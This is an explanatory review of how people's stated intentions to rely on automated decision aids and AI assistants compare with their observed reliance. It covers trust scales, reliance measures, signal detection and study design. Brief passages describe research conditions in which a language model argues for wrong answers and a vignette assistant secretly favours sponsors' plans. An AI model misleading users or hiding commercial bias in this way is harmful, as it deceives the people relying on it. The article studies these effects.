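# Stated and observed reliance on automated decision aids, and the statistical power of reliance studies

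## What is the difference between saying you will rely on an aid and relying on it?

An automated decision aid is a system that gives a person a recommendation or judgement to use in a decision. Examples include simple alarms, scanners that mark suspicious bags for an airport screener, route planners, and chatbots that answer questions about health or money. Researchers often ask people whether they will use such an aid. Asking is quick, but people may not do what they said they would. Engineers and psychologists have studied how people's opinions of automation relate to their use of it since the 1980s.

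In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues had American undergraduates answer 30 questions about science, probability and logic, and then discuss five of them with a language model. For one group of 37, the model argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations, and the students saw the correct answer after each one. In the fifth conversation the model argued against whatever the student had answered, and 61% of the group switched to its answer. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, because the students had been very unsure of their answers to these questions. Afterwards the students rated how likely they would be to follow this advisor in a real situation, and their average was 2.5 on a scale from 1 (not at all likely) to 7 (very likely).

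From the ratings alone, a reader would probably have guessed that most of the group ignored the model. But the students gave their ratings last, so the experiment does not show people saying they would do one thing and then doing another. Both figures also describe the group as a whole, so the students who switched may have been the ones who gave the higher ratings.

### From belief to behaviour

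The most widely cited account of such gaps is *Trust in automation* (2004), by the industrial engineers John Lee and Katrina See. They defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They placed this attitude in a chain taken from the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour.

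A *stated intention to rely* is a person's answer, before or after use, to whether they would follow or use an aid. *Observed reliance* is what the person does with the aid: accepting its advice, moving towards that advice, switching the aid on or delegating a task to it. For example, an airport screener has watched a scanner find knives that were hard to see, and believes that it finds most of them. This belief leads the screener to trust the scanner and plan to open every bag it marks. On the next shift, the screener either opens a marked bag or waves it through.

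In Lee and See's words, "Trust guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", because other influences affect whether people form an intention to rely on an aid and whether they carry it out. Influences on the intention include workload, the effort of engaging the aid, the perceived risk, and people's confidence in their own ability to do the job by hand. A plant operator may trust an automatic controller and still plan to run the pump manually because they trust their own skill more. An operator who does intend to use the controller may run out of time to switch it on, or set it up wrongly.

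A stated intention seems likely to predict behaviour better than a trust rating does, because it is closer to the act, but only if the person had the right situation in mind when answering. The students in the opening case had rated their confidence in their original answers at 91% on average for the questions in the first four conversations, and at 21% for the question in the fifth. When the model disagreed with them, 35% of the group gave in during the fourth conversation and 61% during the fifth. Jones and colleagues suggest low confidence as the likely reason for the rise. A question about "a real situation" does not specify whether the person should imagine being confident or unsure of their own answer.

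Using an aid also changes people's beliefs about it, because they see how it performs. People who never switch it on may have little chance to learn that it works. An opinion given after using an aid is therefore partly a result of having used it, so a match between that opinion and the earlier behaviour does not show that the opinion caused the behaviour.

People may also rely on an aid less than their statements suggest. Lee and See cite 2002 work by Mary Dzindolet and colleagues in which people said they preferred automated aids to human ones, yet were more likely to reject help from the automated aids.

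Here, "trust" means only the attitude, but not all researchers use the word this way. A popular definition from organisational research, proposed by Roger Mayer and colleagues in 1995, makes trust a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. That is close to an intention, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisors, adopts a version of this definition. Lee and See objected that if trust already includes the intention or the act, a researcher can no longer separate its effect from the effects of workload and self-confidence. In *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021) found that researchers who set out to measure the attitude still often measure something related, such as a belief about the system's competence or the behaviour itself. Trust is also not necessary for reliance, because a person may think little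 of a system and still have to rely on it, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) points out.

### Four kinds of statement

Researchers compare behaviour with statements that differ in when people make them and what they are about. People make a forecast before they use the aid. They read a description of it, perhaps see an example, and say how often they will follow it. They have little or no experience with the aid, but researchers can later check the forecast against how often people actually follow it.

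An intention stated after use is based on experience, but it usually concerns decisions that the study never observes. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), which compared a chatbot with a graphical display as support for industrial tasks, measured "intended reliance" by asking participants, after they had used the system, how willing they were to rely on it in later tasks. The rating in the opening case is also an intention stated after use, although the researchers' label for it, "Reliable", sounds like a judgement of the model's accuracy. If such an intention doesn't match what the person did earlier, the person may simply have changed their mind, as the students had good reason to do after watching the model mislead them four times.

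*Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports interviews with students about where they turn for help. The students were openly sceptical of AI but described using it a great deal. They held human experts in high regard but avoided them for fear of looking incompetent. This gap between trust and reliance comes from the students' recollections, and nobody observed the use itself. Faulty memory or a wish to make a good impression could have affected what they said about both trust and reliance.

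People can rate their trust in an aid without being asked what they would do with it. For this reason, *Trustworthy FinAInce* (2026), a study of how people judge AI financial advice, treats trust and intended reliance separately. Other studies pool them. For example, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) combines answers about trust, belief and intention into a single score for "subjective reliance". People with higher scores followed the AI's advice more often, but we can't tell from a pooled score whether their trust or their intentions predicted this.

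### Compliance, reliance and dependence

Behaviour has its own terms, which come from research on alarms and other warning systems. *Compliance* means acting on an alert, while *reliance*, in the narrow sense, means taking no action when there is no alert. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, follows the engineer Joachim Meyer in this distinction. Patton uses *dependence* to cover both behaviours, as well as the use of automation that gives no alerts, such as a self-driving system.

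The distinction matters because different faults reduce the two behaviours. False alarms reduce compliance, so people respond late or stop responding. Missed events reduce reliance in the narrow sense, so people start checking for themselves while the alarm is quiet. A screener might open every bag that the scanner marks and also search many that it does not. This screener could truthfully answer either yes or no to the question "Do you rely on the scanner?"

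From here on, "reliance" has the broad sense that Patton calls "dependence". The term is neutral, because a person who follows a wrong recommendation relies on the aid as much as one who follows a right one. *Appropriate reliance* means following the aid when it is right and not following it when it is wrong.

### Three comparisons

People's stated reliance on an aid can match their actual reliance in one respect but not in another. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each use two versions of an aid, one accurate and one much less accurate. Before using each version, they say what share of its recommendations they will follow. A researcher then records the share they actually follow.

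| | Accurate aid: says | Accurate aid: does | Inaccurate aid: says | Inaccurate aid: does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 70% | 50% | 50% |
| Ben | 60% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Carla | 70% | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Average | 60% | 80% | 60% | 60% |

Stated and observed reliance can be compared in three ways. The first is rank order between people, or whether those who say they will rely more do rely more. Here they do, with both versions of the aid. The second is the average level, or whether people rely as much as they say they will. All three people rely 20 percentage points more than they said with the accurate aid, and exactly as much as they said with the inaccurate one. The third is the response to conditions, where a condition is the version of the aid, its description or the task to which a participant is assigned. When the aid gets worse, observed reliance falls by 20 percentage points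 and stated reliance does not change.

A researcher who had tested only the inaccurate aid would have concluded that people forecast their own reliance perfectly. Average stated and observed reliance can also match when individual forecasts are wrong. If Ana and Carla swapped their behaviour with the inaccurate aid, the averages would still match, but the person who said they would rely on it most would rely on it least.

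In the same experiment as the opening case, another group of students talked to a model that had been right in all of the first four conversations. They rated their likelihood of following it at 4.1, and 95% of them switched to its answer in the fifth. Stated and observed reliance therefore moved in the same direction between the two groups. We can conclude less about average level than the figures suggest, because 2.5 on a seven-point scale does not correspond to any particular percentage of advice followed. Assessing rank order would require each student's rating and choice, which group averages do not provide.

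To compare rank order, researchers mostly report a *correlation*, written r, which runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together across people. In the table, r is 1 for both versions of the aid because a gap that is the same for everyone doesn't affect the correlation. The square of r is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes with variation in the other. Patton averaged published correlations between trust ratings and dependence and got .15, or about 2% of the variation. The journal version of that review, *The relationship of trust and dependence* (Patton and Wickens, 2024), also describes the average correlation as quite low.

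Researchers commonly measure the difference between two conditions with the *effect size d*, which is the difference between the group means divided by the standard deviation within the groups (how widely individuals spread around their group's mean). If the share of advice that people follow has a standard deviation of 20 points, and one condition raises the mean by 10 points, d is 0.5. A correlation can be converted to d with the formula r = d/√(d² + 4), so an r of .15 corresponds to a d of about 0.3.

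A *p value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below .05. In the opening experiment, p was .005 for the difference between 95% and 61%. A third group, whose model had been right half the time, switched in 80% of cases, and p was .081 for the difference between this group and the 61% group. That counts as a null result, but a 19-point gap is hardly evidence that the two track records had the same effect. Statistical power measures how likely a study of this size is to detect a real gap that large.

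A *confidence interval* is a range around an estimate, usually computed by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For an estimate of 61% from 37 students, the interval runs from about 45% to 75%. All of it is above the 40% expected by chance, but it includes values below 50%, so it doesn't establish whether most students in such a position would follow the model.

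## How are stated and observed reliance measured?

The quickest way to measure a stated intention is to ask one question. Jones and colleagues, for example, asked students to rate how likely they would be to follow the advisor. Researchers can repeat a single question many times during a task without disrupting it much, but if a participant misreads it, there are no answers to other questions to offset the error.

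To reduce this problem, researchers average the answers to several similar questions. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (McGrath, Lack and colleagues, 2025) used three statements about intention, which people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The first is a prediction: "I expect that I would follow the system's recommendation." The second is the same but without "I expect that". The third is closer to a wish: "I would like to follow the system's recommendation in this situation." A person could wish to follow an aid and still predict that they won't, but participants hardly distinguished the three statements. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently people answer the items of a scale and has a maximum of 1, was .96 or .97 in each of the paper's four studies.

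None of the three statements mentions how often the person would follow the system. Someone could give a rating of 6 because they are fairly sure they would follow one particular recommendation, or because they expect to follow most recommendations.

### The Trust in Automation Scale

Many studies measure trust, either alongside intention or instead of it. The published questionnaire they use most is the 12-item Trust in Automation Scale, which Jian, Bisantz and Drury introduced in 2000. People rate each item from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven items express trust, such as "The system is dependable" and "I am confident in the system". The other five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". None of the items is about following a recommendation. To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust ratings, so that 7 becomes 1 and 6 becomes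 2, and then average all twelve.

Reversing some items limits the effect of careless answers. Someone who ticks 6 for every item gets a score of 4.3, close to the middle of the scale.

A single score makes sense only if distrust is the opposite of trust, as Jian and colleagues concluded. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, tested this with 1,485 people, who each watched one video of an AI system working well and one of a system failing, for example a chatbot saying that the sky was brown. A statistical model with a single dimension fitted their answers badly. A model with separate dimensions for trust and distrust fitted better, although one of its fit measures was still outside the limit the researchers had set. Trust and distrust scores correlated at −.70, so they shared about half of their variation. The researchers recommend reporting two scores.

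McGrath and colleagues also found two dimensions but kept the single score because people answered the twelve items so consistently. They noted that the second dimension might come from the reversed wording rather than a separate attitude. The choice between one score and two matters for reliance because a person may use a chatbot every day and check everything it says. This person could score high on both trust and distrust if the two were scored separately, but a single score would place them near the middle, next to someone who has no opinion.

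### The three-item short form

Twelve questions are too many to ask repeatedly during a task, so McGrath and colleagues also made a short version. People rate how confident they are in "the AI assistant", how reliable it is and how far they can trust it.

They chose these items using two studies of 270 Americans each. Every participant read a short story about using an AI application, such as a self-driving car or an assistant for choosing a phone plan. In the first study, the application had served the user well or badly the last time. In one bad version, the assistant's top plan had poor reception and too little data. The second study varied the system's honesty, and in the bad version the assistant had put sponsors' plans first without saying so. Participants then filled in the 12-item scale and the three intention items. The researchers looked for trust items that fitted well with the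 rest of the scale and correlated strongly with intention.

Two further studies, of 182 and 180 people, tested the short form with the phone-plan stories. About half of each sample answered the full scale and the rest answered the short one. Both versions separated the good assistant from the bad one very clearly:

| | Full scale | Short form |
|---|---|---|
| Effect size d, good or bad performance | 1.6 | 2.1 |
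| Effect size d, honest or dishonest assistant | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| Variation in intention explained, performance study | 80% | 85% |
| Variation in intention explained, honesty study | 76% | 88% |

The percentages come from statistical models that also included age, gender, education, general tendencies to trust people and machines, and which story the person had read. Adding the short trust score to these predictors raised the explained variation by 23 percentage points in the performance study and 37 in the honesty study.

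These results support using the short form in place of the full scale. They are much weaker evidence on whether either version predicts reliance, because nobody in the four studies used an aid. The researchers tested trust scores against stated intentions, and they had picked the three items partly because they correlated with intentions. Participants also rated trust and intention consecutively, for the same imagined assistant, on similar seven-point scales.

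In McGrath and colleagues' first two studies, the item "I can trust the AI assistant" correlated with intention at between .81 and .92. The average correlation between trust and behaviour in Patton's review was .15. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because McGrath and colleagues combined people who had read about a good system with people who had read about a bad one, which makes a correlation larger. Still, the gap is wide enough that a strong correlation with intention can't replace a test against behaviour. McGrath and colleagues also call for studies that measure what people do.

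### Generous ratings and altered items

Kohn and colleagues report that, in earlier tests, people's answers on the 12-item scale leaned towards the trusting end, and the scale detected differences less well than some other scales. If people already give a mediocre aid 5 or 6 out of 7, a much better aid has little room to score higher, so a study may miss a real difference in trust.

Researchers also change the wording of questionnaires. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the original items, for example by replacing "the system" with "the artificial intelligence". People judge a technology differently depending on what it is called, so a validation of the old wording may not hold for the new one. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers the same 12-item scale, also warns that altering a validated measure's components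 can easily undermine it. Scharowski and colleagues changed "system" to "AI" in their own study, and McGrath and colleagues' short form refers to "the AI assistant", but both groups, unlike most researchers, checked the quality of the altered version.

In their review of about thirty ways to measure trust in automation, Kohn and colleagues found that researchers used their own questions more often than any published measure. Often they asked only one, such as "To what degree do you trust this system?" Using different questions makes it hard to compare results between studies. Kohn and colleagues don't reject short measures, but they recommend taking the items from a validated scale.

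### Ways to count reliance

To measure observed reliance, researchers have to decide which behaviour counts. In a typical experiment, a person answers a question, sees the aid's recommendation and then gives a final answer. The *agreement rate* is the share of final answers that match the recommendation. The *switch rate* is the share of initial disagreements with the aid in which the person changes to the aid's answer.

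For numerical estimates, researchers can measure how far a person moves towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

If someone values a used car at €10,000, sees the aid's estimate of €14,000, and settles on €11,000, the weight of advice is 1,000/4,000, or 0.25. The score is 0 if the person ignores the advice, 1 if they adopt it completely, negative if they move away from it, and above 1 if they overshoot it. It is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, and when the two are very close, a trivial change of mind can produce a very large score.

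*Delegation* means handing the whole task to the aid, and researchers usually measure how often people do this. Someone who delegates may never see an individual recommendation, so there may be no agreement or switch rate to calculate. Kohn and colleagues regard delegation as a stronger sign of trust than leaving an automatic system running, because the person actively gives up control. They also list behaviours that suggest distrust, such as taking control back or double-checking the aid's work. The agreement rate does not capture double-checking, because a person who verifies each recommendation and then accepts it scores as high as one who accepts everything unread.

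None of these measures accounts for whether the aid was right. *Over-reliance* means following wrong recommendations, and *under-reliance* means not following right ones. Two newer measures cover only cases in which the person and the aid at first disagree and one of them is right. *Relative AI reliance* is the rate at which people switch to the aid's answer when their own first answer was wrong and the aid was right. *Relative self-reliance* is the rate at which people keep their own answer when it was right and the aid was wrong.

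### One person, forty trials

For example, a person might make 40 decisions with two options each. The aid is right in 30 of them. The person's first answer matches the aid's in 24 decisions and differs in 16. When the answers match, the person keeps theirs.

| | Aid right | Aid wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer agrees with the aid | 20 | 4 | 24 |
| First answer differs, person switches | 6 | 2 | 8 |
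| First answer differs, person keeps it | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 30 | 10 | 40 |

The final answer matches the recommendation in 24 + 8 = 32 trials, so the agreement rate is 80%. The person switches in 8 of the 16 disagreements, a switch rate of 50%. Relative AI reliance is 6 out of 10, or 60%, and relative self-reliance is 4 out of 6, or 67%.

An agreement rate of 80% overstates this person's reliance on the aid, because they would have agreed with it in 60% of trials without seeing its advice. Only the rise from 60% to 80% shows the aid's influence. Two judges who work independently, one right 65% of the time (as this person is at first) and the other 75%, will agree in about 58% of two-option decisions simply because both are right or both are wrong.

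The person's accuracy rises from 65% to 75%, the same as the aid's accuracy on its own. Someone who accepted every recommendation would also have reached 75%, so accuracy can't show whether the person judged well when to follow the aid.

Peters and Scharlau (2025) collected real data of this kind in *Interacting with fallible AI*. Their 131 participants sorted images or geometric shapes into two categories, first alone and then, at least a day later, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. When the advice contradicted their earlier answer, they adopted it in 74% of cases if it was right and in 35% if it was wrong, which gives a relative AI reliance of 74% and a relative self-reliance of 65%. (The "yes" and "no" columns for switching in their table are swapped, as its other counts show.) Some participants would probably have changed their answers without any advice because of the delay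 between sessions.

### Telling right from wrong advice

A person can follow more right recommendations either by getting better at recognising them or by following more recommendations of every kind. Signal detection theory, a method for studying decisions under uncertainty, separates the two. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applies it to cases of initial disagreement. The *hit rate* is the share of right recommendations that the person accepts, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of wrong ones. The two measures are:

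d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first measure, d′ ("d prime"), is *discrimination*, or how well the person tells right advice from wrong. It is 0 for someone who accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The second, c, is the person's general leaning. It is negative for someone who tends to accept advice and positive for someone who tends to reject it.

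In the 16 disagreements of the example, the hit rate is 60% and the false-alarm rate is 33%. This gives a d′ of 0.68 and a c of 0.09, so the person has some ability to spot wrong advice and almost no leaning towards or against the aid's advice. Across all 40 trials, the person ends up with the aid's answer in 26 of the 30 where the aid is right and 6 of the 10 where it is wrong. This gives a c of −0.68, which makes the person look markedly inclined to follow the aid, mostly because the count includes the 24 trials in which they had already reached the same answer alone.

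With few trials, a person may accept all of the right recommendations or none of the wrong ones, and z is infinite for shares of 0 and 100%. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a common correction that adds one half to each count and one to each total. The example's hit rate becomes 6.5/11, or 59%, and its d′ falls from 0.68 to 0.60. The correction is meant only to prevent infinite values, but it changes d′ noticeably here because 16 disagreements are too few to estimate one person's d′ precisely.

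The same paper also gives a formula for the best leaning, which depends on how often the advice is wrong and how harmful each kind of mistake is. Over-reliance means being more lenient towards the advice than this best leaning. In the example's disagreements, the aid is right 10 times and wrong 6 times. If both kinds of mistake are equally harmful, the person should overrule the aid only when the signs of an error are at least 1.67 (10/6) times as likely with wrong advice as with right advice. By this standard the person is too cautious, because they overrule the aid too readily. They are right in 10 of the 16 disagreements, the same number as if they had always switched to the aid's answer. With the same discrimination and the best leaning, they could expect to be right in about 10.7.

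An experiment by Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, shows why the distinction matters in practice. They asked 240 people to judge whether used cars were overpriced, with help from an AI that was right in 75% of cases. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw separate verdicts from the photographs and the technical data, with explanations. Final accuracy was 61.8% in the first group and 66.9% in the second, which could suggest that the richer display helped people judge the advice. But the second group followed more advice of both kinds:

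| | Verdict only | Separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Leaning (c) | −0.31 | −0.56 |

The last two rows follow from the group percentages. Discrimination hardly differed between the groups, but the group with the richer display leaned much more towards the AI. Its accuracy improved mainly because it followed a mostly accurate aid more often. Both groups would have been more accurate if they had accepted all of the AI's advice.

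Participants in this experiment saw the advice from the start, so they gave no first answers, and the table includes agreement that they might have reached alone. *Beyond AI advice* avoids this problem, where necessary, by comparing advised people with a control group. If 40% of unadvised people and 70% of advised people choose the option that the aid recommends, the advice has moved the group by 30 of a possible 60 percentage points, which gives an estimated acceptance rate of 50%.

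Peters and Scharlau used signal detection differently, to measure how well people did the sorting task itself. Average d′ was 0.95 when people worked alone, 2.46 when the advice was right and 0.28 when it was wrong. If people had relied on the advice appropriately, d′ would have risen with right advice and stayed near 0.95 with wrong advice. It fell to 0.28, so wrong advice misled people on average.

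### Little agreement on what to report

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, the review by Muhammad Raees and Konstantinos Papangelis, covers 22 experiments that set out to measure appropriate reliance. No measure appears in all of them:

| Measure | Studies out of 22 |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of final decisions | 16 |
| Over-reliance | 13 |
| Relative AI reliance | 10 |
| Relative self-reliance | 9 |
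| Under-reliance | 8 |
| Agreement rate | 8 |

The most common measure is accuracy, which depends on both the person's own skill and their use of the aid. Over-reliance gets more attention than under-reliance, even though rejecting correct advice causes as many mistakes as accepting wrong advice when both happen equally often.

Raees and Papangelis found three rival views of appropriate reliance. Ten studies take what they call the traditional view, in which a person's final answer should match the aid's when the aid is right and differ when it is wrong. Another ten use relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance, which exclude cases where the person's first answer already matched the aid's. The remaining two examine whether the technology dominates the person, helpfully or harmfully, and classify every combination of first answer, advice and final answer.

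In four of the example's trials, the person and the aid made the same mistake. The traditional view counts these trials as over-reliance. The relative measures exclude them because the person would have been wrong anyway. Counting them is also reasonable, because the advice may have discouraged the person from thinking again.

As a result, the same 40 trials give very different figures for over-reliance. The person followed 6 of the 10 wrong recommendations, which is 60%. They gave up a right answer in 2 of the 6 cases where they could have done so, which is 33%. The formula in the review's appendix divides those 2 cases by all 16 disagreements, which gives 12.5%. A reader comparing "over-reliance" between two papers needs to check what each divided by. The appendix also swaps the numerator and denominator in the formula for weight of advice, so the person who moved a quarter of the way towards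 the aid's car price would score 4 instead of 0.25.

Of the 22 studies, 20 also included questionnaires, mostly about confidence, trust, mental effort and usefulness. The review does not list intention to rely among these measures. The closest is a preference for using the AI over the alternatives, which four studies measured. Research on appropriate reliance therefore has few stated intentions to compare with its plentiful behavioural data.

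### What does "Would you rely on this aid?" correspond to?

The person in the example could correctly answer this question in several ways. They could say "yes, mostly", because 80% of their final answers match the aid's, or "about half the time", because that is how often they switch to the aid's answer when it differs from their own.

The question is about general willingness to use the aid, so the closest behavioural measure is an overall rate or a general leaning. It doesn't correspond to relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance. To forecast those, people would have to say how often they will follow the aid when it is right and when it is wrong, but they don't know whether it is right when they decide. They could estimate how well they will spot errors, but that is a belief about their own skill, not an intention.

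Whether a person's forecast of their reliance should be compared with the agreement rate or the switch rate depends on what they take "rely" to mean. Some people would say that they rely on an aid whenever they use its answer, while others would count only the times it changed their mind. A researcher can settle this by asking "In how many of the 40 decisions will your final answer match the aid's?" or "When the aid disagrees with your first answer, how often will you switch to its answer?" Without such wording, even the direction of an error is unclear. If the person in the example had forecast 65% reliance, the forecast would be 15 percentage points below the agreement rate and 15 points above the switch rate.

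## How do study designs affect the comparison?

Even when the question is clear, the comparison between stated and observed reliance depends on who answers it, when they answer it and what kind of decision they then face. Depending on the design, people's words and actions can look more or less similar than they are.

### The same people or separate groups

If the same people state an intention and then use the aid, researchers can compare what each person said with what they did. But asking the question may change the behaviour. Someone who has just said they will follow an aid half the time may try to keep to that, which makes the forecast look more accurate than it otherwise would.

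To avoid this problem, *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured people's stated preference for using a chatbot and their actual use in separate groups. This design allows only averages to be compared, because each participant provided just one of the two measures.

Asking people about their future behaviour can change it. In *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015) combined 116 tests with almost 55,000 participants. The tests compared people who had answered a question about their intentions or future behaviour with people who had not. Asking made the behaviour more common, with an average d of 0.24, or 0.15 after adjusting for studies that probably went unpublished. If the share of advice that people follow has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, a d of 0.24 would raise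 that share by about 5 points.

The effect was 0.38 in laboratories and 0.17 in the field, and it shrank as more time passed between the question and the behaviour. In a typical reliance experiment, participants answer the question minutes before the behaviour, so the design resembles the tests with the larger effects. Asking people to predict their behaviour had an effect of 0.29 and asking about their intentions had an effect of 0.12, but the difference was not significant.

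A more recent review, *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020), found a smaller effect, averaging 0.06 across 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 participants. In the six trials with plans registered in advance, the average was −0.02 (confidence interval −0.07 to 0.04). Registration makes it harder to report only the outcomes that worked, so these six deserve more weight. However, at least five of them measured behaviour three to six months after the question, so they can't rule out a larger effect within a single session. Both reviews are also an indirect guide to decision aids, because they cover behaviours such as exercising, giving blood and attending a screening.

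Both also measured whether questions raise or lower a behaviour on average. A question could make people's actions match their answers more closely without changing the average, if enthusiasts then relied on the aid more and sceptics less. Wood and colleagues describe studies in which asking made a behaviour less common among people who disliked it. One explanation is that the question brings to mind an existing attitude, which then guides the behaviour. Such an effect would inflate the correlation between stated and observed reliance.

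Researchers can test whether asking people for a forecast changes how they use the aid by randomly assigning participants to three groups. One group makes a forecast and then uses the aid, another only uses the aid, and the third only makes a forecast. If the first two groups use the aid in the same way, asking probably made little difference, and the first group's correlation between forecast and use is easier to trust.

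### Before or after use

People who predict their reliance on an aid before using it have to guess how well it will perform. They will probably rely on it more than they predicted if it performs better than they expected, and less if it performs worse. The gap between stated and observed reliance then partly reflects what they learned about the aid, even if they knew how much they would rely on an aid of the quality they expected.

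Using an aid can also make people more likely to use it again. In another of their experiments, Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to complete two simple tasks with a chatbot or alone, then let them choose whether to use the chatbot for two more. Those who had started with the chatbot used it for 44.5% of the later tasks, and the others for 27.7%. People who forecast their use before the first task may not expect this effect, so their forecasts can be too low. The gap between forecast and observed use can also grow the longer researchers observe them.

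When people state how much they relied on an aid after using it, they partly base their answer on what they remember doing. A study that compares such statements with the earlier behaviour will therefore tend to find too small a gap between stated and observed reliance.

Researchers can avoid both problems by asking participants halfway through the study how much they expect to rely on the aid in the remaining decisions. By then, participants know the aid but haven't yet made those decisions.

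### Imagined and real decisions

Many studies describe a decision instead of asking people to make one. In *AI Advisor or Human Expert?*, Stachowicz and Idzikowska gave 212 people three hypothetical decisions, about airline tickets, a winter jacket and a stock market investment. The participants then reported how willing they would be to use the same adviser again after a bad outcome. Nobody lost any money, so the answers depend on how well participants could imagine their reaction to a loss.

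One body of evidence suggests that imagined decisions make people look more reluctant to use AI than they are. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 effects from 76,142 people, compares reactions to AI with reactions to humans who do the same job. The average d was −0.21, which means that people responded somewhat less favourably to AI. According to its abstract, the effects shrink as studies become more realistic. The detailed results, published online under the heading *Descriptive Statistics*, support this only weakly:

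| Feature of the study | Effect with the feature | Effect without it | p for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome is a behaviour | −0.14 | −0.23 | .29 |
| Choices have real consequences for participants | −0.16 | −0.22 | .54 |
| Field setting | −0.25 | −0.21 | .80 |
| Online sample | −0.26 | −0.16 | .18 |
| Each participant responds to both AI and human | −0.38 | −0.19 | .04 |

Reluctance was lower when researchers measured behaviour or attached real consequences to choices, but neither difference was significant, and reluctance tended to be higher in field studies. The evidence is limited, because only 67 of the 440 effects concern behaviour. The standard error in the first row implies a confidence interval of about −0.07 to 0.25 for the difference of 0.09, so the true difference could be zero or larger than the average reluctance itself.

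The last row matters for experiments that test whether what people say changes with the conditions. People who encounter both an AI and a human can compare them directly, so they may express a stronger preference than people who encounter only one. This explanation is uncertain because the studies also differed in other ways.

Money at stake can make people rely on an aid less or more. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* cites evidence that people follow wrong advice less often when a correct answer is worth more to them, presumably because they check more carefully. An experiment with nothing at stake would then overstate their reliance. But a bonus for correct answers also gives people a reason to follow the aid more if it is more accurate than they are. When researchers ask people what they would do in a serious decision and then observe them making a trivial one, the gap between stated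 and observed reliance partly reflects the difference in stakes, which can shift the gap in either direction.

### One step or two

In a *one-step* procedure, people see the aid's advice together with the task and answer once. In a *two-step* procedure, they answer alone, then see the advice and give a final answer. Of the 22 studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, 20 used a two-step procedure and 4 used a one-step procedure, so at least two used both.

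Researchers favour two-step designs, in which people answer before and after seeing the aid's advice, because they can't calculate a switch rate without a first answer. With one step, they can calculate only an agreement rate, which looks high compared with a forecast of how often the aid will change the person's mind. But outside experiments, many chatbot users never write down their own answer first, and having to do so might change how they treat the advice.

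Earlier studies suggested that people are more independent when they follow a two-step procedure, giving their own answer before seeing the AI's. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, describe a study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often under this procedure. In another study, by Zana Buçinca and colleagues, the procedure reduced over-reliance more than explanations did, and people also reported less trust.

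Spillner and colleagues tested the procedure with 300 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and analysed data from 298. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. Each saw the records of the same 15 students, with grades, exams passed, family background and tuition debt, and judged whether each student would graduate or drop out. An AI predicted the outcome for every student and was wrong about four, an accuracy of 73%.

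The researchers varied the number of steps and whether the AI explained its predictions by highlighting the three most relevant facts in the student's record. This produced four groups of 72 to 78 people. Participants learned whether their decisions were right only at the end. After the last student, they rated their trust in the AI from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire.

Average trust was 3.22, slightly above the midpoint, and the number of steps had no significant overall effect on it. But the effect of two steps depended significantly on whether people saw explanations:

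| Average trust | One step | Two steps |
|---|---|---|
| With explanations | 3.09 | 3.34 |
| Without explanations | 3.25 | 3.20 |

Behaviour followed a different pattern. Across all groups, people's final answers agreed with the AI's predictions 73% of the time. The two-step procedure seemed to raise agreement slightly, but not significantly (p = .06). The procedure did significantly increase over-reliance (p = .001), with or without explanations. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of accepting a wrong prediction were about 1.6 times as high with two steps as with one. Someone who would accept 40% of wrong predictions with one step would therefore accept about 51% with two.

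People in the two-step groups switched to the AI's answer in 35% of disagreements. Together with the agreement rate, this implies that roughly 59% of their first answers already matched the AI's. In most cases of agreement, therefore, people had reached the AI's answer on their own.

Trust correlated at .25 with both the agreement rate and the switch rate, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation in each. The two measures of behaviour correlated with each other at .70. Spillner and colleagues conclude that trust and reliance are related but that researchers should measure them separately.

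The increase in over-reliance contradicts the earlier findings, and the reason is unclear. Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already thought about a case became more open to the AI's prediction. Buçinca and colleagues had also used a different task and compared two steps with one step plus an explanation. In the new study, everyone saw the same four wrong predictions, and a different four might have produced a different result.

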